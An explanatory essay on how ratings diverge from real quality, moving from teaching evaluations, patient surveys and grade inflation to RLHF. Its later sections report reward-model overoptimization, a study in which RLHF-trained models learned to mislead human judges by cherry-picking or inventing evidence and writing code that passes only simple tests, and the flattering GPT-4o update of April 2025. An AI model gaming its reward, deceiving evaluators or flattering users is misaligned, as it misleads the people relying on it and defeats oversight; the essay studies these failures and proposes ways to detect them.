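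Even in Houston, the feeling of learning did not match the test results for some students. The table gives the estimated benefit of the active session, in standard deviations, for students with higher and lower first-year grades.

| First-year grades | Test score | Feeling of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half | +0.05 | +0.48 |
| Lower half | +0.48 | +0.64 |

The stronger students felt they had learned considerably more, but their scores barely rose. This suggests that students were partly reporting how much they had enjoyed the session, though the estimates are imprecise (the gap of 0.43 between the two test results has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.82).

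Results from ordinary courses are more like those from Harvard. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5 per cent of students in classes with a lot of group activity agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 per cent in classes with little. Other differences between the courses may have contributed, including the one named in the title, how instructors ran the activities. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, found that a more active statistics workshop was associated with more knowledge and confidence but not with better evaluations. The study had only 39 students, so it could have missed a moderate difference in evaluations in either direction.

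Effort should distort ratings less when raters know the subject. At Harvard, the feeling of learning matched test results better among students who started with more knowledge of physics. Telling students what to expect may also help. In another course, the instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining why effective learning can feel like failure. By the end of the semester, over 65 per cent of students said their opinion of active learning had improved, although some might have changed their minds without the talk.

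### Smooth lectures and Dr Fox

Students may mistake the ease of following a lecture, which psychologists call fluency, for knowledge they will still have the next day. In an experiment that Deslauriers and colleagues describe, Carpenter and colleagues (2013) showed students a short video of either a fluent lecturer or one who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Students who saw the fluent lecturer expected to remember more but recalled about as much as the others.

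In *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 22-minute lecture. Students again rated the fluent instructor higher but did not consistently score better on a test. This time, they were not more confident overall about what they had learned. Witherby and Carpenter (2022) found that fluency in online lectures raised the instructor's ratings and students' impression of their learning, but not the learning itself. The effect on approval is more consistent than the effect on confidence.

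Laboratory results on fluency may not fully apply to real study. According to Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* (2016), highly contrived differences in how easy material is to perceive are unlikely to harm students' study habits outside the laboratory. But the article recommends research on more realistic differences, such as Carpenter's work on lecturers.

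The Harvard team also found that fluency mattered. They measured it by how strongly students agreed that the instructor was effective, because students in interviews took "effective" to mean clear, organised and smooth. Students who agreed more strongly reported 0.51 standard deviations more learning, and once the researchers allowed for this, the teaching method no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. But the measure is also an approval rating, so a student who was pleased with the class could have rated both the instructor and their own learning highly.

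In the best-known experiment on style and substance, in 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to give an entertaining lecture with no real content and introduced him as "Dr. Fox". The audience liked him, and the researchers claimed that a good performer could persuade students that they had learned something. Critics of student ratings have cited the study ever since.

Peer and Babad, in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to new audiences and asked whether they had learned anything. People enjoyed the lecture but did not believe they had learned from it. Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, says this contradicts the original study. It does contradict the claim that audiences imagined they had learned, but they still approved of an empty lecture, which is a problem for a university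 that promotes lecturers on approval.

The Harvard students may have been easier to mislead than Dr Fox's audience because their lectures did have content. People can notice that they learned nothing from an hour of nonsense, but it is much harder for them to tell whether they understood 60 or 80 per cent of a lecture on fluids.

In an experiment described by Discover, 207 students watched lectures that varied separately in expressiveness and amount of content, then rated the lecturer and took a 26-item test. Students learned more when lectures had more content and also when they were expressive, so expressive lecturers deserved some of their higher ratings. Ratings reflected the amount of content only when the delivery was dull. Delivery should therefore distort ratings little when lecturers are about equally polished, and most when one is far more entertaining than the rest.

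### Liking one thing and rating another

Most questionnaires ask about several qualities, but a rater who likes someone may score all of them more generously, which is called the halo effect. For an experiment reported in *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) filmed two interviews with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with an accent. In one he was warm and said that discussion with students stimulated him. In the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because students couldn't otherwise be trusted to do the reading.

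Each of 118 students at the University of Michigan watched one of the interviews. On an eight-point scale, those who saw the warm version liked him much better (5.48 against 3.18). Most of them also found his appearance appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found it irritating. The students who saw the warm version also had more favourable opinions of his mannerisms and accent.

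He might have smiled more when he was being warm, so the researchers showed 34 other students the videos without sound. These students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions, which suggests that his answers caused the difference. The silent videos couldn't show whether his accent was harsher in the cold interview, so the result for accent is less certain.

The students did not notice the influence. Most of those the researchers asked said that liking or disliking the instructor had not affected their other ratings. Those who had seen the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less. A rater's sincere claim to have judged each quality separately is therefore weak evidence that she did.

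Correlated scores do not prove a halo effect, since a conscientious teacher may be both clear and punctual. The halo should be weaker when a question has a definite answer, such as whether the teacher returned an essay within a week. But an experiment with teachers' names found that even ratings of punctuality can be distorted.

### Labels and expectations

People can form an impression before the service begins. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, researchers told some students that a lecturer was warm and others that he was cold. Those who expected a warm person rated him as more effective, more humorous and less irritable. Calling him a professor of social psychology or of physical education made no difference. Kelley (1950) had studied the same pair of words after Solomon Asch found that replacing "warm" with "cold" in a list of adjectives changed people's whole impression of the person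 described.

In these experiments, ratings moved towards what people expected. Patients' ratings seem to move the other way, since the usual explanation for them is that people who expect little are easily satisfied. Both can happen, depending on how much the experience leaves open to interpretation. A student who expects a lecturer to be warm may take a dry remark as a joke. A two-hour wait is harder to reinterpret, and a patient who was promised ten minutes will be more annoyed by it than one who expected a long wait. A good reputation may therefore raise a provider's ratings where quality is ambiguous and lower them where a failure is obvious.

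The second effect is less well established than the first, because no experiment described here randomly raised or lowered patients' expectations and then gave them identical care. Expectations should matter less when raters have dealt with the provider for a long time, and when the providers being compared serve similar people.

### The same teacher under another name

A name can also create expectations. MacNell and colleagues (2015) studied an online course in which two teaching assistants, a man and a woman, communicated with students mainly through discussion boards. Each assistant taught one group under their own name and a second under their colleague's. Both returned assignments to all the groups at the same time, but students rated the assistant with the man's name 0.80 points higher for promptness on a five-point scale.

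Boring, Ottoboni and Stark (2016), in *Student evaluations of teaching (mostly) do not measure teaching effectiveness*, reanalysed the 43 ratings. If the name made no difference, each student would have given the same score in either of an assistant's two groups. The researchers therefore reshuffled students between those groups 100,000 times and counted how often a gap as large as the real one appeared. It appeared about 1 per cent of the time for promptness and 12 per cent of the time for the overall rating, so the overall rating alone is weak evidence of bias. But a test that combined all 15 questions found almost no chance that the pattern was accidental.

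The study gives good evidence that the name affected these students' answers but a poor estimate of how much. It had only two assistants, and in a sample this small the clearest gaps in ratings are probably exaggerated. Arbuckle and Williams, whose experiment Boring and colleagues describe, had 352 students listen to a lecture in a neutral voice and watch slides with a stick figure, so they never saw the lecturer. The rating form described the lecturer as male or female, and young or old. Students told the lecturer was a young man gave the highest ratings, particularly for enthusiasm and a meaningful tone of voice, although everyone had heard the same voice.

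Boring and colleagues also analysed 23,001 ratings of 379 instructors at a French university, where students could not choose individual instructors. Men got higher ratings on average, but their students did no better, and perhaps slightly worse, in the final exam, so better teaching doesn't explain the higher ratings. The preference for men came mainly from male students in France and mainly from female students in the online course, so a university could not correct the bias by adding a fixed number of points to every woman's score.

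Boring and colleagues conclude that ratings depend more on gender and expected grades than on effective teaching. Their comparison is somewhat unfair to the ratings because gender is known exactly, while teaching effectiveness is estimated from noisy exam results. Across the French courses, ratings and exam results correlated at only 0.04, but, as with the calculus sections, averages from 10 to 24 students are too noisy to produce a high correlation. The correlation between gender and ratings was also small in some subjects, at 0.11 in political institutions and 0.04 in political science.

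Gender cannot affect a rating if the rater does not know it. It is easy to hide in a written answer or a marked essay, but not over a semester of seminars.

### What patients remember

Most people rate an experience after it has ended, and they do not remember every minute equally. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, asked 154 people to report their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The patients' later judgements of the whole examination correlated with their pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes, but hardly at all with its length, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes.

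Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) then tested the effect of the ending in *Memories of colonoscopy*, a randomised trial of 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Despite the extra discomfort, these patients remembered the whole examination as slightly less unpleasant (4.4 on a ten-point scale, against 4.9 for the others). A doctor who worked quickly but finished at a painful moment could therefore get a lower rating than a slower colleague who caused more pain in total.

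Someone who remembers an examination as dreadful may skip the next one. Patients who had the longer procedure were somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy. A remembered score is therefore a reasonable measure if the aim is to bring people back, but a poor one if the aim is to minimise their pain. Patients' ratings should match the pain they felt if care is brief or much the same throughout, or if someone asks them about the pain while they still feel it.

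### Who fills in the form

Even accurate answers give a misleading average if the people who reply are not representative. Suppose that 70 of 100 patients at one hospital are satisfied. Half of the satisfied patients return the survey, but only 30 per cent of the others do, perhaps because they want nothing more to do with the hospital. The hospital receives 35 favourable replies and 9 unfavourable ones, and reports that about 80 per cent of its patients are satisfied. A second hospital satisfies 75 of its 100 patients, and half of each group replies. It reports 75 per cent and looks worse than the first, although it satisfied more patients.

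A low response rate therefore does not by itself spoil a comparison. The second hospital heard from only half of its patients, and its survey result was still accurate. Comparisons become misleading when satisfied and dissatisfied people reply at different rates and this difference varies between providers.

Surveys miss people who have already left. A lecturer might have 100 students, of whom 70 would give a rating of 4 and 30 a rating of 2, for an average of 3.4. If the 30 unhappy students drop the course before the survey, the average rises to 4.0, even though the lecturer has lost the students who most needed help. Patients who change doctors and parents who move their child to another nursery can raise an average in the same way.

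This problem should be small where nearly everyone stays and answers. The French university made its ratings compulsory, and almost all students responded. But the ratings still favoured male teachers and correlated with the grades students had received so far, so the high response rate removed only one source of error.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose that a teacher's average rating consists of

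average rating = true quality + shared error + average of individual errors

The shared error is whatever shifts all of this teacher's raters in the same direction, such as a name or a polished delivery. The individual errors come from things like a headache, a missed bus or one student's unusual expectations. If the shared error has a standard deviation of *S* across teachers and the individual errors have a standard deviation of *N* and are independent, the typical error in an average of *n* ratings is

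√(*S*² + *N*²/*n*)

Let *N* be 1 point on a five-point scale and *S* be 0.3.

| Raters | Error from individual raters | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Going from 10 raters to 100 improves accuracy noticeably, but adding another 900 barely improves it. A thousand raters with this shared error are no more accurate than 11 raters without it. A large sample also makes the result look more precise than it is, because the usual margin of error reflects only the individual errors.

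Hidden quality, fluency, the effort a course demands and the teacher's gender mostly produce errors that raters share. An individual's mood, memory and expectations mostly produce noise, but their effects can also be shared. If a clinic ends every procedure abruptly, or serves a neighbourhood where people expect a lot, surveying more of its patients will not remove the error.

The effect of weather on ratings in Milan should average out over several courses, but not over more students in the same room, because they all experience the same weather.

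An error that parents share does little harm to a comparison if it affects every nursery equally, as when parents are generous towards nurseries in general. It skews the comparison when it raises the ratings of only some nurseries, such as those with a charming director.

Different kinds of judges can also make the same mistake. Inglis (2019) describes e-Proofs, online presentations that took mathematics students through a proof with audio and graphics. Students' comments, their ratings and a review by expert colleagues were all favourable. But students who used e-Proofs remembered less than those who read a textbook, apparently because the presentations saved them the work of constructing their own explanations. The judges could see how clear the e-Proofs were but not how much students would remember. Carpenter, Witherby and Tauber (2020), in *On Students’ (Mis)judgments of Learning and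 Teaching Effectiveness*, review other cases in which less effort and more fluency made students overestimate their learning.

### When ratings should track well

Ratings should work best when raters can see the relevant behaviour, learn the result before they answer, and compare it with what they would have got elsewhere. Meeting only some of these conditions may not be enough. A patient can see every stitch in a cut hand but not know for a week whether it will heal cleanly. The boys in Cabot's study saw their counsellors for years and knew how their own lives had turned out, but they could not know how they would have fared without the visits.

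To judge effectiveness, raters also have to compare results. By the end of the second class, every student in the Harvard experiment had tried both methods, and those in the active class still felt that they had learned less. They could compare how the two classes felt, but they had not seen how each had affected their scores. When the researchers later showed the results to the 17 students they interviewed, 14 said that seeing them would change how they studied.

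Swimming lessons nearly meet all the conditions. Parents can watch from the side of the pool, and within a few months they know whether their child can swim a length. They can also see how children in the next lane are progressing with another teacher. Parents may still overrate a cheerful instructor or underrate one whose group started out afraid of the water. But an instructor whose pupils cannot swim by the summer will find it hard to stay popular, however charming they are.

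## What happens when approval is rewarded?

Ratings can be a fair measure of teachers or doctors who ignore them. Once a rating affects people's pay or jobs, they have a reason to do whatever raises it most easily. Steven Kerr, a management scholar, described the general problem in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). One of his examples was the university, which hoped for good teaching but rewarded professors almost entirely for research. Paying professors for their students' ratings at least rewards something related to teaching, but whether it improves the teaching depends partly on what professors give up to earn the ratings.

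### Two kinds of effort, one bonus

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled workers who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. A bonus for one task makes workers put more effort into it but can draw effort away from the rest. This can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it can measure output well and its workers would respond strongly to a bonus.

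Take a carer who divides her effort between treatment, *t*, and hospitality, *h*. Treatment includes checking for pressure sores, and hospitality includes chatting over tea. She cares about her patients and values a unit of either at 1. Her effort costs her ½*t*² + ½*h*² + ½*th*, where the last term means that the more she does of one, the more tiring it is to add a unit of the other. Patients rate her 0.3*t* + 0.9*h*, the same weights as in the example of the thorough and friendly doctors, and her employer pays her *s* times that rating. She chooses *t* and *h* to maximise

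*t* + *h* + *s*(0.3*t* + 0.9*h*) − ½*t*² − ½*h*² − ½*th*

At her best choice, one more unit of either kind of effort would bring exactly as much as it costs:

1 + 0.3*s* = *t* + ½*h*

1 + 0.9*s* = *h* + ½*t*

Solving the two equations gives *t* = 0.667 − 0.2*s* and *h* = 0.667 + *s*.

| Bonus per rating point (*s*) | Treatment | Hospitality | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 1.17 | 1.22 |
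| 1 | 0.47 | 1.67 | 1.64 |

The full bonus doubles the rating but cuts the clinician's treatment effort by 30 per cent. The rating does track treatment, since these patients notice it and give higher ratings for it. But hospitality earns her three times as much per unit of effort, and working on it tires her for everything else, including treatment.

Without the shared cost, *t* would be 1 + 0.3*s* and *h* would be 1 + 0.9*s*, so the bonus would increase both. If the shared cost is *c* × *th*, the bonus reduces treatment when *c* is greater than one-third (0.3/0.9). A carer with a free afternoon can check for sores and then stay for tea, so her *c* is low. In a 15-minute visit, *c* is high because each minute of conversation leaves a minute less for the check.

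Whether the bonus is a mistake also depends on what the employer wants. The full bonus increases hospitality by one unit and reduces treatment by 0.2 units. A hospice might accept that, but for an employer who values a unit of treatment more than five units of hospitality, the bonus makes the care worse. The example also assumes that the carer values treatment for its own sake. If she cared about neither task, she would provide no treatment with or without the bonus, so paying for hospitality could not reduce it.

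### Grades in exchange for ratings

Lecturers can please students with generous marks and shorter reading lists, which also save the lecturers work. Rewarding lecturers for high ratings can therefore make courses easier even if they have plenty of time. Stroebe (2016), in *Why Good Teaching Evaluations May Reward Bad Teaching*, considers this a major cause of grade inflation in the United States, where average grades have risen for decades while students have spent less time studying.

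The argument is that students like high grades and light workloads, and give high ratings to lecturers who provide them. Universities use the ratings to decide pay and promotion, so lecturers mark more generously and ask for less work. Stroebe points out that lecturers need not do this cynically. A lecturer with poor ratings may spend more class time on the hardest topics, drop two other topics to make room, and keep the change because the ratings improve.

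The evidence is strongest for the students' part in this, which is to give higher ratings to professors who mark leniently. *Student Evaluations of Teaching Encourages Poor Teaching and Contributes to Grade Inflation* (Stroebe, 2020) describes a policy at Wellesley College in Massachusetts that capped average grades in introductory and intermediate courses at B+. In the departments that had marked leniently, grades fell, and the share of students who strongly recommended their professor fell by 5 per cent. Because the college imposed the change, better teaching cannot explain why higher grades had gone with higher ratings there. Some students may have been protesting against the policy, which the college dropped in 2019.

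In a small survey published in 1980, 38 per cent of respondents at the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse said they had made their courses easier because of ratings, and 22 per cent said they covered less material. Lecturers who resent ratings may have been more likely to reply. At another state university, lecturers without permanent posts gave grades half a point higher, on the usual four-point scale, than colleagues with tenure. They depend more on their ratings, which may explain the difference, but they may also teach different courses. Small gifts may also raise ratings. In one experiment, classes that received chocolate bars on the day of the survey gave average ratings of 4.07, against 3.85 for classes that did not.

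The history of grades fits the argument less well. The share of US colleges that collected ratings rose from 29 per cent in 1973 to 68 per cent in 1983 and 86 per cent in 1993. Average grades rose by 0.10 to 0.15 points per decade from the 1980s, which fits the argument. But they had also risen steeply in the 1960s, before most colleges collected ratings, and levelled off in the 1970s, while ratings were spreading quickly. By 2006, 43 per cent of letter grades were As, 28 percentage points more than in 1960, and 16 of those points came before 1988.

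Grades have also risen much less in physics, chemistry and mathematics, although lecturers in those subjects want good ratings too. Stroebe suggests that these subjects leave lecturers less freedom to decide how much students must learn. That is plausible, but the lecturers could still have marked more generously.

Lecturers also have reasons to mark generously that do not involve ratings. When Cornell University began to publish each course's median grade, the proportion of courses with a median of A rose by 16 per cent, but the proportion of students enrolled in them rose by 42 per cent. A department that needs students would respond to that demand by marking generously even if students did not rate their courses.

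Ratings probably encourage lenient marking, but that explains little of the fall in study time. Students' total time in class and studying fell from 40 hours a week in 1961 to 27 in 2003. In an analysis of nearly 8,000 classes, Babcock estimated that students study about 0.94 hours less per week for a class when they expect a grade one point higher. If that applies to each of five courses, a 0.3-point rise in expected grades would account for about 1.4 hours of the 13-hour fall.

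### Medicare and the pain questions

Since October 2012, Medicare has withheld part of its payments to most US hospitals and returned the money according to their performance. The withheld share rose from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, and patients' answers to the HCAHPS survey came to count for about a quarter of a hospital's score. About 0.5 per cent of a hospital's Medicare payments therefore depends on those answers.

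Papanicolas, Figueroa and colleagues (2017), in *Patient Hospital Experience Improved Modestly*, found no evidence that these payments improved patients' experience. Scores rose a little between 2008 and 2014, but mostly before the payments began, and they also rose at hospitals outside the scheme. Medicare had already been publishing the scores, so hospitals that cared about their reputation may have made the easy improvements by then. (Competition for patients was another reason to please them.)

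Critics worried more about opioids. HCAHPS originally asked patients how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. During an epidemic of opioid addiction, many doctors feared that hospitals would prescribe more of these drugs to improve their scores. Medicare dropped the pain questions from its payment formula starting with the 2018 financial year, although it said it knew of no study linking the scores to prescribing. It replaced them in the survey with questions about how staff had talked about pain, and in 2019 it removed those too.

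The available studies give little support to the fear that paying hospitals for high satisfaction scores leads doctors to prescribe more opioids. Lee and colleagues (2017) compared Michigan hospitals and found no relationship between the amount of opioids patients received after surgery and the hospitals' scores on survey questions about pain. Schwartz and colleagues (2014) found that emergency patients who received painkillers, including opioids, were no more satisfied than those who did not. If opioids do not raise scores, prescribing more of them does not earn a hospital more money. But doctors may not have known that, and neither study compared prescribing before and after the payments began.

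These findings may still be consistent with the drop in satisfaction when doctors refused requests for pain medication, because many patients never ask for a particular drug. A patient who asks for an opioid and is turned down may be annoyed, while one who didn't ask may be content with a milder painkiller and an explanation.

The incentive was also tiny. The pain questions were one of eight parts of the survey score, so they determined roughly 0.06 per cent of a hospital's Medicare payments, and the money went to the hospital rather than the doctor who wrote the prescription. Some doctors' own pay depends on their patients' satisfaction, which is a much stronger incentive than the one Medicare removed.

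### When raters know what is at stake

Rewards can also change how people rate. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) studied an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers and rate them afterwards. Average ratings rose strongly over the years, and better work explained only part of the increase. Employers knew that a low rating could cost a freelancer future jobs, and most did not want to cause that over mediocre work. As more freelancers got five stars, four stars became more damaging, so even employers with mild complaints gave five.

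The marketplace also collected private feedback, which it did not at first show to other employers, and those scores did not rise in the same way. The private scores started to rise too when the company began publishing their averages. This is good evidence that employers had been inflating their ratings because of the consequences, since what changed was who would see the answers.

Freelancers in such a market may behave as before, or even improve. Buyers still lose information, because a good freelancer and an adequate one both have five stars. University grades have the same problem when nearly half of them are As.

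### Training a model on approval

A hospital's pay may depend slightly on ratings, but developers of AI systems have used approval to shape the model itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually has four steps:

1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one. People do this for thousands of prompts.
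3. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step runs over and over without a person reading the answers.

The scores in the third step have a definite meaning. If answer A has the score *r*ₐ and answer B has *r*ᵦ, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

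1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ))

A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two points means 88 per cent.

A bad answer may get a high score because the reward model predicted people's choices wrongly or because people preferred the worse answer. More comparisons can help with the reward model's mistakes, but they do not correct an error that the raters share.

### Too much of a good score

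Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training pushes a language model hard to score well with an imperfect reward model. Asking people to judge every version of the model would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, as developers would train them on people's choices. They then trained a language model to score well with a smaller reward model and checked the results with the large one.

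They also measured how far training had moved the language model from where it started. For this they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ. With *d* as its square root, true quality followed

*d*(α − β log *d*)

where the starting model has a quality of zero. The constant α governs the early gains, and β governs how fast the reward model's mistakes eat into them. Quality peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1 and is back to zero where log *d* = α/β, which is about 2.7 times as far from the start.

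If α is 1 and β is 0.4, quality peaks at 1.79 when *d* is about 4.5, drops to 1.35 when *d* is 8, and returns to zero when *d* is about 12.2. With further training, the model becomes worse than it was at the start. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted their results, and they note that it probably fails when *d* is very close to zero, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

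To produce this fall in quality, the reward model's errors must be more than random noise. For example, training may lead the model towards unusual answers that the reward model has never learned to judge. If the reward model's score were true quality plus simple noise, some high scores would be lucky, as with teachers' raw value-added, but quality would still rise with the score, only more slowly.

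Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger language models gained less from the training but did not over-optimise more. Developers often penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve quality at any given distance from the starting model, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the settings.

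### Do the curves hold for newer models?

Some later methods adjust the language model directly to fit people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that quality can rise and then fall with these methods too. When GPT-4 judged quality, the 2022 formula fitted the results well, but so did a simple quadratic curve in *d*. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise and fall than for that exact formula.

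One possible remedy for over-optimisation is to ask people for new comparisons as the model changes, so that the reward model learns about the kinds of answers the model now writes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeatedly retraining the reward model slowed over-optimisation, but each round brought a smaller gain than the last.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the basic design with newer models. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people, and trained smaller ones, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and used a small reward model to pick the best from groups of various sizes. They recorded the highest true quality achieved at any group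 size.

That peak grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by about 40 per cent. If the gain is strictly proportional to it, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double the gain. Again, the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, since the plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward models.

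Aouad and colleagues also study a simplified version of the problem, in which the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution. They prove that how far training should move the model from its starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Training beyond that point risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes, while stopping earlier misses some of the possible improvement.

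So the difficulty has persisted through four years of better models, at least in simulation. The experiment selected among answers instead of training a model to write them, and all the raters were software. A developer with a large staff of human raters might do better or worse than the formula predicts. These studies also define true quality as the larger reward model's score, so we can't use them to learn what happens when the raters are wrong.

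### More convincing, no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined raters' errors on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. The researchers trained each model with reinforcement learning, then asked people to judge answers from before and after that training without telling them which were which.

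The judges were capable and had an incentive to be accurate. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate before training | Judges' error rate after training |
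|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of this task | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model trained on users' votes | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy barely improved. In the first case in the table, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0 per cent of its answers before training and 65.1 per cent afterwards. An error rate of 58.5 per cent is higher than the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random between two options.

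In that first case, the judges' errors rose by much more than approval. If correctness hardly changed, the judges must have accepted about 11 more wrong answers per hundred and rejected about 5 more right ones. The arguments had evidently become harder to judge in general, as well as more persuasive when wrong. The trained models cherry-picked evidence, sometimes invented it, and made consistent arguments for false conclusions.

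The result for programs needs more caution. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They meant this to imitate people, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with people's judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's judgements and another's. Even so, rewarding programs for passing so few tests can encourage ones that pass simple tests and fail hard ones. The users' votes are more realistic because they came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

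The models had only about 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. More able models might be better at raising approval by being right, but they might also be better at misleading. Judges given an afternoon instead of three minutes would catch more errors, but people who use an assistant to avoid reading a long document will not spend that long checking.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

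OpenAI learned at a much larger scale that rewarding approval can go wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

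A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals that measure, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

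Each change had looked beneficial by itself, which could happen even if the changes together encouraged flattery. Suppose the main signal takes one point off a flattering answer, and two new signals each add 0.6. With only one of them, flattery still loses 0.4 points, so testing that change alone would not reveal a problem. With both, flattery gains 0.2 points, and training starts to encourage it.

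OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The new version did well on standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it again mostly measured approval. A model that had become better at winning approval without becoming more useful would have passed. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users' response was positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

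The episode does not show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any use of thumbs up in training risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI defended the signal as often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Both views can be right, because a thumbs down may reliably identify a broken answer even if a thumbs up cannot distinguish good advice from flattery. That weakness in the thumbs up would be consistent with how people rate sycophantic assistants in experiments.

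OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy before each release and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users liked the model. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight than immediate reactions. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue for going further and offering a version of each assistant trained for users' long-term well-being, measured by things like regret and progress towards their goals.

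Training on later results is difficult because they are rarely reported and hard to trace to a cause. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful, and a company collects far more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a day than reports on how a user's difficult conversation with a sister turned out. If the two are speaking again six months later, the assistant's advice is only one possible reason. Asking users much later how satisfied they are would at least catch advice they came to regret, but it would not catch all bad advice, as the grateful men in the Cambridge-Somerville study show.

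## How is a divergence detected, and what makes ratings more informative?

An organisation can find out whether ratings reward effective behaviour only by comparing them with a measure that pleasing the rater does not affect. OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update measured little except approval, so it was a poor test for flattery.

### Planting a mistake

One way to detect a divergence is to create a difference in quality on purpose. An AI company could take 200 answers that experts have confirmed are correct and write a second version of each with one mistake, such as a wrong dose, keeping the length, tone and layout the same. It would then show each rater one version of each answer, chosen at random. Trained checkers would look for mistakes in the same answers without knowing which versions contained them. If the checkers find the mistakes but the ratings barely differ between the two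 versions, the ratings do not track this kind of accuracy.

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that correct answers average 4.3 out of 5 and flawed ones 4.2, that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, and that the checkers catch 90 per cent of the mistakes. The effect of a mistake on the rating is

(4.3 − 4.2) / 0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations

If the ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, a random rating of a correct answer will be higher than a random rating of a flawed one about 53.5 per cent of the time, barely above chance. The company would need about 1,000 ratings of each version to have a good chance of detecting the gap. Other things that raters like could easily outweigh it. If an extra paragraph raises a rating by 0.3, the company could add both a paragraph and a mistake to every answer, and its average rating would still rise by 0.2.

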